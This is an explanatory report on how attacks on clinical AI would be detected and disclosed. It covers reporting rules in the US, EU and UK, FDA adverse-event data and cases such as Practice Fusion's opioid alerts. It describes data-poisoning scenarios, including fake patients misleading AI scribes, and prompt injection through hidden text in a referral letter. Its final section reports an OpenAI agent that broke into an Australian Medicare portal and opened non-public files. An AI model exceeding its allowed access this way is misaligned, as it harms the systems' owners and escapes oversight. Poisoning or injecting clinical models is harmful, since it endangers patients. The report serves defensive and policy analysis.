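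The case also shows why a local baseline matters. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes the gap to differences between the patients Epic used to evaluate the model and those in the later test. A hospital that has never measured a model's performance on its own patients cannot tell whether someone has damaged the model or whether it never worked well there.

The second failure was discovered by luck. A healthy London man in his mid-twenties got a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the man thought the letter was an administrative error. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis.

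They looked at his medical record and found a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, along with the drugs and doses he was supposedly taking, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

A staff member had already spotted the mistake but, according to the NHS, was distracted while correcting the summary and saved the original version by accident. The NHS called it a one-off human error. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

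Nothing suggests an attack, but a doctored hospital letter could have produced a similar record. Finding the error depended on the patient's age and good health, the timing of his blood test, and a nurse who asked. If he had been 65 and overweight, the diagnosis might have seemed plausible to everyone. An attacker would also have chosen a more believable address. An NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never learn of such an error.

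### How long the Karolinska researchers think detection would take

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, the analysis led by Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, describes eight hypothetical poisoning attacks and estimates how long each might go unnoticed. These are the only detailed estimates of that delay.

| Hypothetical attack | Estimated time before detection |
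|---|---|
| Insider adds doctored images to the data for a pneumonia model | 6 to 12 months |
| Insider gives biased feedback to a language model that advises on treatment | 6 to 12 months |
| Insider gives false feedback to a system that schedules operations | 3 to 6 months |
| One hospital corrupts a cancer model that many hospitals train together | More than a year |
| Fake patients tell scripted stories to doctors who use AI scribes | More than a year, or never |
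| Insider alters past records used to allocate organs | 3 to 5 years |
| Insider alters past records used for triage in a crisis | More than a year |
| Someone poisons a model at the supplier | More than a year |

The researchers based these estimates on expert judgement and say that none of the scenarios is a documented incident. They rated their confidence as "medium" for five scenarios, "low" for three and "high" for none.

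The figures also vary within the paper. The abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, a later passage gives 6 to 24 months for models with a backdoor, and the conclusion puts detection often at 12 to 24 months or more. For the crisis triage attack, the table gives more than a year, but the text gives 6 to 12 months after the crisis. One summary presents the delays as part of the study's "empirical findings", so anyone who saw only that passage could think the researchers had timed real attacks.

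The reasons behind the estimates are more useful than the numbers. In the organ scenario, detection is slow because the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year and survival takes years to measure. In the supplier scenario, each hospital sees only a small part of the pattern. The hypothetical hospital with five extra misses has both problems. Its seven-year wait suggests that several years is a reasonable guess for how long it would take to detect a small attack.

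The estimates may be too short because they mostly describe when someone would find a suspicious pattern, and showing that it was deliberate could take much longer. Until then, doctors might blame existing inequalities in care, as in the same paper's lung-cancer example.

### Does privacy law make attacks harder to find?

The Karolinska-led researchers also argue that privacy law hinders detection. To find some attacks, a hospital would have to look for patterns across many patients' records. They say that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limit this kind of analysis. They call the result a paradox because a hospital can get the evidence it needs to justify the search only by doing the search.

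The paper acknowledges that HIPAA and the GDPR both allow hospitals to use data for running their services and for legitimate security purposes. It concludes that the difficulties are "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The abstract omits this qualification when it says that privacy rules substantially delay detection.

The argument is weakest for a hospital checking its own software. Counting the tumours a model missed does not require the hospital to make a decision about any patient, and most US hospitals with predictive AI say they already monitor at least some of it under HIPAA. Forty hospitals could also pool their results without sharing medical records if each sent only two numbers, how many diseased scans it had confirmed and how many of those the software had missed.

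The argument is stronger for the attack with fake patients. In that scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. AI scribes record the visits, and the hospital later trains other models on the notes. The appointments are real and the bills are accurate, so ordinary fraud checks might find nothing. To detect the scheme, a hospital would have to compare what identifiable patients said and treat some of them as suspects, which raises serious privacy and discrimination problems.

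Privacy also makes attacks harder to detect in federated learning, where hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Each hospital sends changes to the model instead of patient records, so the others cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious change. This limit, though, comes partly from the system's design, which hospitals chose because it protects privacy.

Fear of breaking privacy law may limit monitoring more than the law itself does. The researchers say that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for unusual patterns in identifiable records because of the compliance risk. Their source is a 2019 article on privacy and medical data, which may not describe how hospitals monitor AI now.

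## Would a suspected attack be reported and made public?

A hospital that suspected an attack on its AI would not always have to report it, and the public often wouldn't see the report if the hospital made one. Most of the rules apply only if a patient might be seriously harmed or an outsider has accessed personal data. None of the main rules depends on whether someone deliberately changed an AI system's output.

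The table covers an attack that makes clinical AI give a wrong output without stealing any data.

| Route | Who must report it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports (US) | The maker, if the error caused or could cause death or serious injury; the hospital, only if it did | An anonymised report |
| HIPAA breach notices (US) | The hospital, in most cases where an intruder reached patient records | An online entry, if the breach affects at least 500 people |
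| Patient safety organisations (US) | Nobody | Nothing that identifies the case |
| Device rules (EU and UK) | The maker, if the error caused or might cause serious harm | A safety notice, if the maker takes corrective action |
| Data protection law (EU and UK) | The hospital, if changes to personal data put people at risk | Usually nothing |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

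### Device reports in the United States

A device maker must tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The maker normally has 30 days, or five if it must act quickly to protect the public. Federal regulations require less of hospitals, which must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

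Suppose an attacker makes a hospital's software report a clear scan for a patient with a lung tumour, but the radiologist spots the tumour anyway. The hospital has no duty to report this because nobody was injured. If the hospital tells the software's maker, the maker must decide whether the software malfunctioned, which the regulations define as failing to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

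This definition is hard to apply to a product that everyone expects to make mistakes. If software normally misses 10% of diseased scans, one more miss may be within its specification. Evasion also leaves the software unchanged, so the maker could argue that it worked correctly on an image somebody else had altered. It is just as reasonable to argue that the event is reportable, because inadequate design can make it so, and software that a faint pattern can fool is arguably badly designed.

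The duty to report a death or injury is clearer. A maker must report once it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to the harm, whether the cause was an attacker or a bug. It could therefore meet this duty by reporting that a wrong output injured a patient, without anyone discovering that the error was deliberate.

The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database after removing details that identify patients. They include a written description of the event and the maker's comments, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. If a maker suspected tampering and said so in its report, anyone could read it. But makers can report some malfunctions in grouped summaries, which may contain less detail about each one. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial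 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting.

The FDA is more lenient about security flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. In 2016 guidance, it said it did not intend to enforce one of its reporting rules if a maker told its customers about a flaw within 30 days, fixed it within 60 and belonged to a group that shares security information. This encourages makers to fix flaws quickly, but some flaws disclosed to customers may not appear in the FDA's public records.

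### Privacy law and confidential reports in the United States

HIPAA requires a hospital to give notice of a breach, which it defines as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing patient information without permission in a way that compromises its security or privacy. The definition does not mention altering information, but an intruder can rarely alter an X-ray without accessing it. The hospital must treat that access as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the intruder compromised the information. The hospital might argue this if the intruder changed some scans and copied none, but the argument would probably be weak.

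A separate part of HIPAA counts an unauthorised change to patient information as a "security incident", which the hospital must deal with and document. A supplier that handles the hospital's data must report such an incident to the hospital. Neither has to tell the public unless the incident is also a breach.

Larger breaches are more visible to the public. The US health department lists breaches that affect 500 or more people on a public website. Hospitals report smaller breaches once a year to the department, which does not list them individually. The unverified account of the NHS attack describes 340 to 400 altered X-rays. A US hospital that suffered the same attack could stay off the website if it concluded that the intruder had accessed only those images.

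Even a listed attack would be hard to recognise. An entry gives the organisation, the number of people affected and a broad category such as hacking, so it could look just like an entry for stolen records. Affected patients would learn more, because the hospital must send each of them a brief description of what happened. One of them could show the letter to a journalist.

Some attacks do not involve a breach. A patient who hides an instruction in his own referral letter has not accessed anyone else's information. A supplier's employee who poisons training data may be working with de-identified images, which HIPAA does not protect.

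Hospitals can also report to a patient safety organisation, which collects accounts of errors from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Reporting is voluntary under a 2005 federal law, which keeps the reports confidential and generally prevents patients' lawyers from obtaining them, so a doctor can describe a suspicious error without providing evidence to someone who may sue her.

An organisation that hears from forty hospitals might detect something that each of them had dismissed. But it can publish only general lessons that do not identify the hospital or the people involved. Specialists could therefore know about an attack for years without it becoming a confirmed attack. The hospital would still have its other duties, such as reporting a death to the FDA.

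### Reporting in the European Union

EU law requires device makers to report serious incidents to a national regulator, usually within 15 days. These include malfunctions that led, or might have led, to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. In the example of the missed lung tumour, the maker would probably have to report the error even though the radiologist caught it, provided the maker accepted that the software had malfunctioned.

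Reporting has been mandatory for EU makers since 2021, and a new central database changes where they send their reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper, suggests that reporting will become mandatory only when part of the database opens, which seems to be a misunderstanding.

The public mostly sees field safety notices, in which makers tell customers about a problem and how they are correcting it. Ren and colleagues collected notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries and found 179 about the AI devices in their study. If a maker investigated a suspected attack and changed nothing, there might be no notice.

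The GDPR fits these attacks better than HIPAA does because it defines a personal data breach to include the unlawful alteration of data. If an intruder changes a hospital's scans, the hospital must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours, unless the change is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. Regulators do not usually publish these notifications. EU cybersecurity law also covers damage to the integrity of data, but it requires hospitals to report an incident only if the consequences are significant.

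The AI Act will add only a narrow reporting duty for medical devices. Its Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI to report serious incidents, and most AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk. But in the version adopted in 2024, makers of medical devices need to report under Article 73 only if an incident infringes fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against a group of patients. They report other harm under the device rules. An attack that hid tumours would therefore probably not trigger Article 73 if it affected patients at random, but it might if it targeted an ethnic group.

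The EU has also delayed this duty. Its Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The later date appears to apply to medical devices, and the earlier one to systems that triage emergency patients, which the AI Act names separately.

### Reporting in the United Kingdom

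Since June 2025, makers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, and sooner in the most urgent cases. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The UK has kept the GDPR's definition of a breach, so a hospital must tell the ICO about altered patient data on the same terms as in the EU. In the AI Security Wire account, the trust supposedly notified both regulators, and at least that detail is realistic.

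The government plans to change the device rules. A National Commission that advises the MHRA published its recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A timetable is due by spring 2027. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that the government's response makes no immediate legal changes.

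HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports several recommendations that are relevant to attacks. The Commission wants more regular performance reports on AI devices, a better Yellow Card scheme, fines for makers that break the rules, and a process for makers to report declining performance and emerging risks. This last change could be the most useful for finding attacks, because a maker could report that its software had become less accurate before anyone knew why. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether makers had to use the process.

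The public might also learn more if the MHRA adopts a recommendation, described in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, to give people clear information about safety concerns. The Commission treats cybersecurity as a core part of safety, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). That should make it harder for a maker to argue that an attack concerns its IT department and not the device regulator.

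### Scribes and chatbots outside the device rules

The device rules apply only to medical devices, so they don't cover all clinical AI. HTN reports that the MHRA has said scribes are not devices if they are meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. US law also excludes much administrative software. A scribe that also recommends treatment is likely to count as a device, so the same company could have to report errors in one feature but not in another.

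General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside these rules too. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and companies that sell general assistants tend to tell users not to rely on them for medical advice. If ChatGPT told a user he had bixonimania, OpenAI would probably have no duty to report the error to a device regulator, even if the user was harmed.

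This matters because these tools are the most exposed to prompt injection. If hidden text in a referral letter made a scribe leave out a penicillin allergy, and the patient had a severe reaction, there might be no device report. An NHS doctor could record the case in the health service's safety system, but the NHS does not publish individual reports. Data protection law might apply if someone decided that the attacker had unlawfully altered the patient's record.

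Mills & Reeve report that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety risks in England's health care, is looking into hospitals' use of AI scribes. It is doing so partly because hospitals may not understand well enough how to report incidents.

### What studies of the FDA's reports have found

An early study of AI in MAUDE, *More than algorithms* by Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. About 82% involved problems with the data going into the device, and 16% described actual harm.

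An evasion attack, which feeds false data to a working model, would also appear as a problem with incoming data. A report of one would therefore fall into the largest group of reports in Lyell's study, and an analyst would have little reason to pick it out. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of attack as the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect.

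Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them. The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four most common product types make up only 82%. They also caution that a product may have many reports because its maker is unusually careful about reporting.

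The number of reports on scan-reading software varies widely by product type. The type that includes HeartFlow Analysis, which analyses CT scans of the heart, has 101 of the 943 reports, the third-highest total, while software that flags urgent scans has only two. In one case, HeartFlow gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain. A person with diabetes can repeat an odd glucose reading and phone the maker, but a patient whose scan comes back clear has no reason to complain unless symptoms appear. Two reports are therefore weak evidence that the software for flagging urgent scans makes few errors.

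Many of the reports lack basic facts, and Babic and colleagues found that those about AI devices were worse than average.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the counts in the paper work out at about 65%. Location and date matter most for finding attacks. An analyst could not tell from these fields whether a run of similar errors came from one place in the same month.

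Makers often can't supply the missing information. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor wrote that the user had refused to help it investigate, and in another that it had received no reply after several attempts. A maker that can't establish what happened to an ordinary meter has little chance of showing that someone altered a reading on its way to an app.

The database also divides events into only three main types, none of which describes a deliberate act. Of the 943 reports, 857 were classified as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Classifying the last two as deaths was a mistake, because according to the reports the device was not to blame.

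More detailed codes describe the problem with the device. Ren and colleagues used the top level of an international scheme, which has 27 categories, including software, output and usage. The FDA's more detailed list includes computer security problems and unauthorised access to a computer system, which would fit a case where an intruder broke into a hospital's network and altered scans. But the list does not appear to have a code for misleading a model without a break-in, as a patient could with a doctored photograph or letter. A reporter will also choose a security code only if she already suspects an attack.

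Ren and colleagues found nothing in MAUDE or the European safety notices for 826 of the 903 AI devices they studied. Makers had recalled 22 of those 826, more than half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. Problems serious enough for a recall can therefore be missing from both sources, or at least be recorded in a way that researchers could not match to the device.

None of these three studies of device reports set out to look for manipulation. A search for it would be slow, because the most useful evidence is in the written descriptions. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* tried to automate part of a similar search across several regulators' databases, but the software was not accurate enough, and many records needed manual screening. MAUDE could already contain a report of an attack that no one has recognised.

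### How many device problems go unreported

The best-known measurement of under-reporting dates from 1986, when the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for the US Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals were also less likely to report the more serious problems. A 1990 law first required hospitals to report deaths and injuries, so the share reported may be higher today.

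A more recent estimate covers patient harm of all kinds. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2012 that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that reviewers found in the records of Medicare patients hospitalized in 2008. Staff often had not thought of the harm as something to report. A case that never enters the hospital's own system is unlikely to reach a regulator.

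Nobody appears to have measured the reporting rate for clinical AI, and it can't be worked out from MAUDE alone. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that the database can't show how common any type of event is, partly because some events may go unreported. In the UK, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) drew 761 responses. Health professionals who responded were concerned about under-reporting of safety incidents in general and blamed heavy workloads. Some did not know that Yellow Card covers medical devices, including those with AI.

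The 1% and 14% figures don't apply directly to attacks. If a hospital proved that an intruder had altered its scans, lawyers, insurers and perhaps the police would get involved, and a report would be far more likely than for a faulty pump. An odd result that nobody had investigated would probably be no more likely to be reported than any other device problem.

### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to disclose

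Liability is the most obvious reason a suspected attack might go unreported. A doctor who reports that an AI system misled her into missing a tumour is also reporting her own mistake. Mills & Reeve describe the Commission's concern about "liability sinks", where clinicians and hospitals take the blame for errors that the AI system helped to cause. Between 77% and 88% of respondents to the call for evidence, depending on the group, thought the law on liability for clinical AI was inadequate or had gaps. The trade body techUK reports in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that its members see a "climate of fear" among both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems.

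To reduce this fear, US regulations state that a device report is not an admission that the device caused harm. But a patient's lawyer can also read the reports in MAUDE and could use one to decide what to investigate.

Suppliers have mixed motives for reporting a suspected attack. Blaming a criminal may be less damaging than admitting that a product doesn't work, so a supplier might be quick to call an error an attack. But customers would want to know why its security had failed, and rivals would use the story in sales meetings. If the evidence of tampering is weak and a simple software fix is available, the supplier would probably do better commercially to ship the fix and describe it as an improvement.

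Contracts can also discourage disclosure, because a hospital that has agreed to keep product details confidential may worry about discussing the product's faults. US rules stop developers of certified patient-record software from silencing customers about security problems, but many clinical AI companies do not make such software. The National Commission recommends that UK contracts define each side's responsibilities more clearly, which would help most if the contracts also specified who must report a suspected attack.

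The risk that others will copy an attack is a better reason to delay disclosure than to withhold it permanently. If an attacker had found a pattern that made a widely used X-ray product miss tumours, publishing the pattern before the maker fixed the flaw could harm patients elsewhere. But the hospital could announce the attack without revealing the pattern. There is even less reason to withhold details of a prompt injection attack, since the basic method is already well known.

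A hospital has the strongest reasons to disclose an attack once it has proof. Concealing a breach can lead to fines, and a cyber insurer may refuse to pay if the hospital did not notify it promptly. By the time the hospital has proof, many people will know about the attack, so it may come out anyway. The hospital also has a strong moral reason to disclose, because other hospitals with the same product can check their own scans only if someone warns them.

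Security researchers have the clearest reason to publish, because their discoveries bring them customers. That may be why the record contains tests such as Mindgard's but no confirmed attacks. Mindgard made its findings public after Doctronic's support desk twice closed its complaint. A hospital in the same position would have had much less to gain from publishing.

A hospital that only suspects an attack has little reason to disclose it. An investigation would take staff away from patients and might find nothing, while switching the software off or installing an update could end the problem the same day. Staying silent would break no rule if nobody had been seriously harmed and the hospital had no sign of a break-in.

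## How have other hidden manipulations in health care come to light?

In the best-documented cases, investigators found hidden interference in documents and computer records, sometimes during an inquiry into something else. There is little sign that clinicians exposed it by noticing bad advice. These cases show how such interference can be discovered and how long that takes, although none of them was an attack on clinical AI.

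### Practice Fusion's opioid alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. Tens of thousands of clinicians used it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company admitted was true. The company made some of its money by charging drug companies for alerts that appeared on the doctor's screen during a consultation. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reported that this was legal if the alerts followed accepted medical guidelines.

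In autumn 2013, Practice Fusion began discussing an alert with a maker of extended-release opioid painkillers. The court papers call the maker "Pharma Co. X", but the US Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations* identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the seller of OxyContin. The companies dropped an early idea to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, and instead designed an alert to increase sales.

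By 2015, publicity about addiction had led doctors to prescribe lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered Purdue an alert to counter this. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They kept the estimate out of the written proposal and planned to explain it in person.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016 and was worth $959,700. Under its terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products, so an auditor who read only the contract would have had little reason to object. Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published advice to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if opioids were needed, to start with short-acting ones. Staff at both companies read the advice while designing the alert but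 did not follow it. Purdue's marketing staff asked for extended-release opioids to appear as an option.

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three stages. It first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If the patient had scored at least 4 twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer pain questionnaire. It then prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and showed a menu that listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, milder painkillers and surgery.

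The menu did not indicate which patients each treatment suited. A patient who came in with a sore back in May and a sprained wrist in July could therefore trigger a prompt offering extended-release opioids, which are meant for severe, continuous pain. But every item on the menu was a real treatment, so a doctor who saw it once would probably have found nothing odd.

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 clinicians. At a meeting the following month, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's own data also showed that only 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had doubts and considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then submitted material for a legal review without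 explaining the commercial aim. The alert continued until spring 2019, by which time it had appeared more than 230 million times.

It is unclear how many extra prescriptions the alerts caused. The US Department of Justice says that clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but these clinicians may already have been treating more patients in pain. The intent is much clearer, since Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alerts was to increase sales of these drugs, according to VermontBiz's *Vermont plays big part in $5 billion fine for Purdue Pharma*.

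### How prosecutors found the scheme

Seven Days traces the discovery to the 2013 death of Annette Monachelli, a 47-year-old innkeeper in Vermont, from a brain haemorrhage. Her husband sued her doctor for failing to arrange a scan. Her electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, but nobody had carried it out.

The doctor's clinic had federal liability protection, so a government lawyer, Owen Foster, defended it. Foster investigated the clinic's record software, made by eClinicalWorks, and found other customers' complaints about dangerous errors. He also found a 2011 whistleblower lawsuit by Brendan Delaney, a former New York City IT employee, who said that faults in the software were affecting prisoners at Rikers Island. The suit had stalled when the Justice Department declined to join it.

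Foster's office revived the suit in Vermont, and the US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* set out the government's own case there. In 2017, eClinicalWorks and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million, and the company did not admit wrongdoing. Delaney received a $30 million reward. The investigators then used what they had learned about record software to look for similar problems at other companies, including Practice Fusion, which had no connection to Monachelli's death.

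Investigators first asked Practice Fusion for documents in March 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Allscripts’ Practice Fusion hit with grand jury subpoena over meaningful use claims*. The company's opioid alert had already been running for eight months, but the request concerned whether its software met federal certification rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena related to EHR certification*. Two years later, after five more requests, the company received a subpoena that also covered kickbacks.

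The date the investigators first learned of the deal with Purdue is not public. Christina Nolan, the US Attorney for Vermont, said her office had discovered it but did not say how, according to AP's *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*.

Practice Fusion did not disclose the manipulation voluntarily. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018, prosecutors told the company that they did not consider it cooperative, and soon afterwards they began investigating partly in secret. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

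Prosecutors announced the settlement on 27 January 2020, about three and a half years after the alert went live. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the $959,700 it had earned from the contract, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. It was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*.

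The civil claims also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. A settlement document from the US Department of Justice dates the earliest arrangement to November 2013, more than six years before the announcement. If these allegations are true, Practice Fusion was selling influence over doctors for years before anyone outside the deals found out.

The evidence of intent was in emails and presentations. Steven Mack, the Practice Fusion executive who dealt with Purdue, admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop, according to the US Department of Justice. Enough survived elsewhere for the published collection to contain more than 400 documents. The statement of facts mentions no doctor who complained about the alert. Some may have complained, but each would have seen only a menu that looked plausible.

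### Why it was not an adversarial attack

The scheme resembles an attack on clinical AI. An outside company paid to change the advice that doctors received, and the doctors took it for neutral medical guidance. The change was small in each consultation and spread over millions of them. A drug company that poisoned a model's training data to promote its product would presumably want much the same result.

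However, Practice Fusion wrote the alert's rules itself, and the software followed them as intended. The companies deceived the doctors, but nobody tricked or broke into the software. The court papers also describe fixed thresholds and a menu, not a model that had learned from examples. If a supplier took money to train a model on falsified data, that would be much closer to an attack, and it would be hard to distinguish corruption from data poisoning.

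The difference also affects how easily an investigator could prove the manipulation. Anyone who obtained Practice Fusion's rules could compare them with the CDC's advice line by line. A model trained on falsified data has no written rule favouring a drug, so an investigator would have to run many invented patients through it and look for a bias. Even a clear bias might have an innocent cause, so the emails might be the only proof that someone had intended it.

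### Pacemakers and insulin pumps

Medical devices have a longer history of demonstrated attacks than clinical AI. In a 2008 laboratory test, US researchers used radio equipment to change the settings of an implantable defibrillator and make it deliver a shock. In 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could take control of his own insulin pump.

In 2017, the FDA advised patients with certain Abbott pacemakers, about 465,000 of them in the United States, to discuss a security update with their doctors. Two years later, it warned that someone near a patient could make certain older Medtronic insulin pumps deliver too much or too little insulin. Both times, the FDA said it knew of no reports of patients harmed through the security flaws, though in 2019 it specified "confirmed" reports. These statements cover only particular products and what the FDA had heard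 by then, so they don't establish that nobody has ever attacked a patient's device.

One reading of the record is that such attacks hardly ever happen. The attacker usually has to be near the victim, can hurt only one person at a time, and earns nothing directly. A would-be murderer also has simpler methods, as is the case with clinical AI. On this reading, researchers keep finding flaws that criminals ignore as useless, because finding flaws is the researchers' job.

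The other possibility is that an attack could happen without anyone recognising it. People with pacemakers already have heart disease, and people who use insulin sometimes have dangerously low blood sugar. A doctor treating either kind of patient after an attack would have an obvious natural explanation and would be unlikely to ask whether someone had sent the device a command.

Insulin pumps and pacemakers keep some evidence of tampering. An insulin pump normally records the time and size of each dose, so a patient might spot one he did not order. But a forged command can be indistinguishable to the pump from one sent by the patient's remote control, in which case the history would show the dose but not who ordered it. A pacemaker stores its settings and some of the heart rhythms it detects, so a clinic could find an altered setting at the next check-up. After a death, doctors often do not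 examine the device. The FDA has advised makers since 2014 to build devices that can detect and log security breaches, but many older devices remain in use.

The first reading seems more likely for pacemakers and pumps, mainly because the attacker gains so little. Some people with diabetes have exploited the pumps' flaws for years to connect old pumps to home-made systems that adjust their insulin automatically. The flaws are therefore usable outside the laboratory, yet no malicious case has been confirmed. The argument is weaker for clinical AI, where one change to a model could affect thousands of patients and some attackers could profit from it.

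Radiology has a similar gap in its records. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says no published data exist on successful attacks on hospital radiology departments. He also says these attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, a claim outsiders can't check without data. The same article cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on health-care organisations in 2025, which are much easier to count because the gangs announce themselves.

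### From the Synnovis attack to a patient's death

Even when everyone knows about an attack, it can take a long time to establish the harm. On 3 June 2024, the Russian criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for the NHS in south-east London. The attack involved ransomware and data theft, and did not target clinical AI. It disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and led two hospital trusts to postpone 1,710 operations, according to Infosecurity's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*.

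One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust reviewed the patient's care, as it normally does after such a death, and found several contributing factors. The trust told HSJ (2025), a health service journal, that one of them was a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. It publicly confirmed this on 25 June 2025, 387 days after the attack.

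The trust must have made the link earlier than that, because it had already discussed the findings with the patient's family, so the 387 days measure how long the public waited rather than how long the investigation took. The trust declined to give the date of death, according to GB News' *NHS cyber attack death confirmed as patient dies after blood test delay*, so the delay between the death and the finding is unknown.

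Working out what Qilin had stolen took even longer. Synnovis took nearly 18 months to finish its forensic investigation, and about two years after the attack, another trust confirmed that its patients were affected, according to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*. Police detained a suspected member of the group in Japan in May 2026, and detectives have since linked him to the attack, according to Cluley's *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (2026).

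The investigators at King's already knew that an attack had slowed the laboratories, and a late blood test is easy to see in a patient's record. If someone had instead secretly changed the result to a normal value and left everything running, the review might have found that staff responded reasonably to it.

### The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an Australian health agency's computer system without the agency noticing. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare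 Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. It was early on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released in parliament.

Here an AI agent broke into a statistics website that does not diagnose or treat anyone, so this was not an attack on clinical AI either. OpenAI says that the agent read program files and settings and created a small test file, but that the company found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The agent does not appear to have altered any medical data.

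OpenAI's security team had found the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs by the company's agents. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency noticed it. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

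Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI, which caused the breach, found it before the government did. The warning went through a routine channel that was badly suited to it, as did Mindgard's messages to Doctronic.

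### Which routes would expose a manipulated model?

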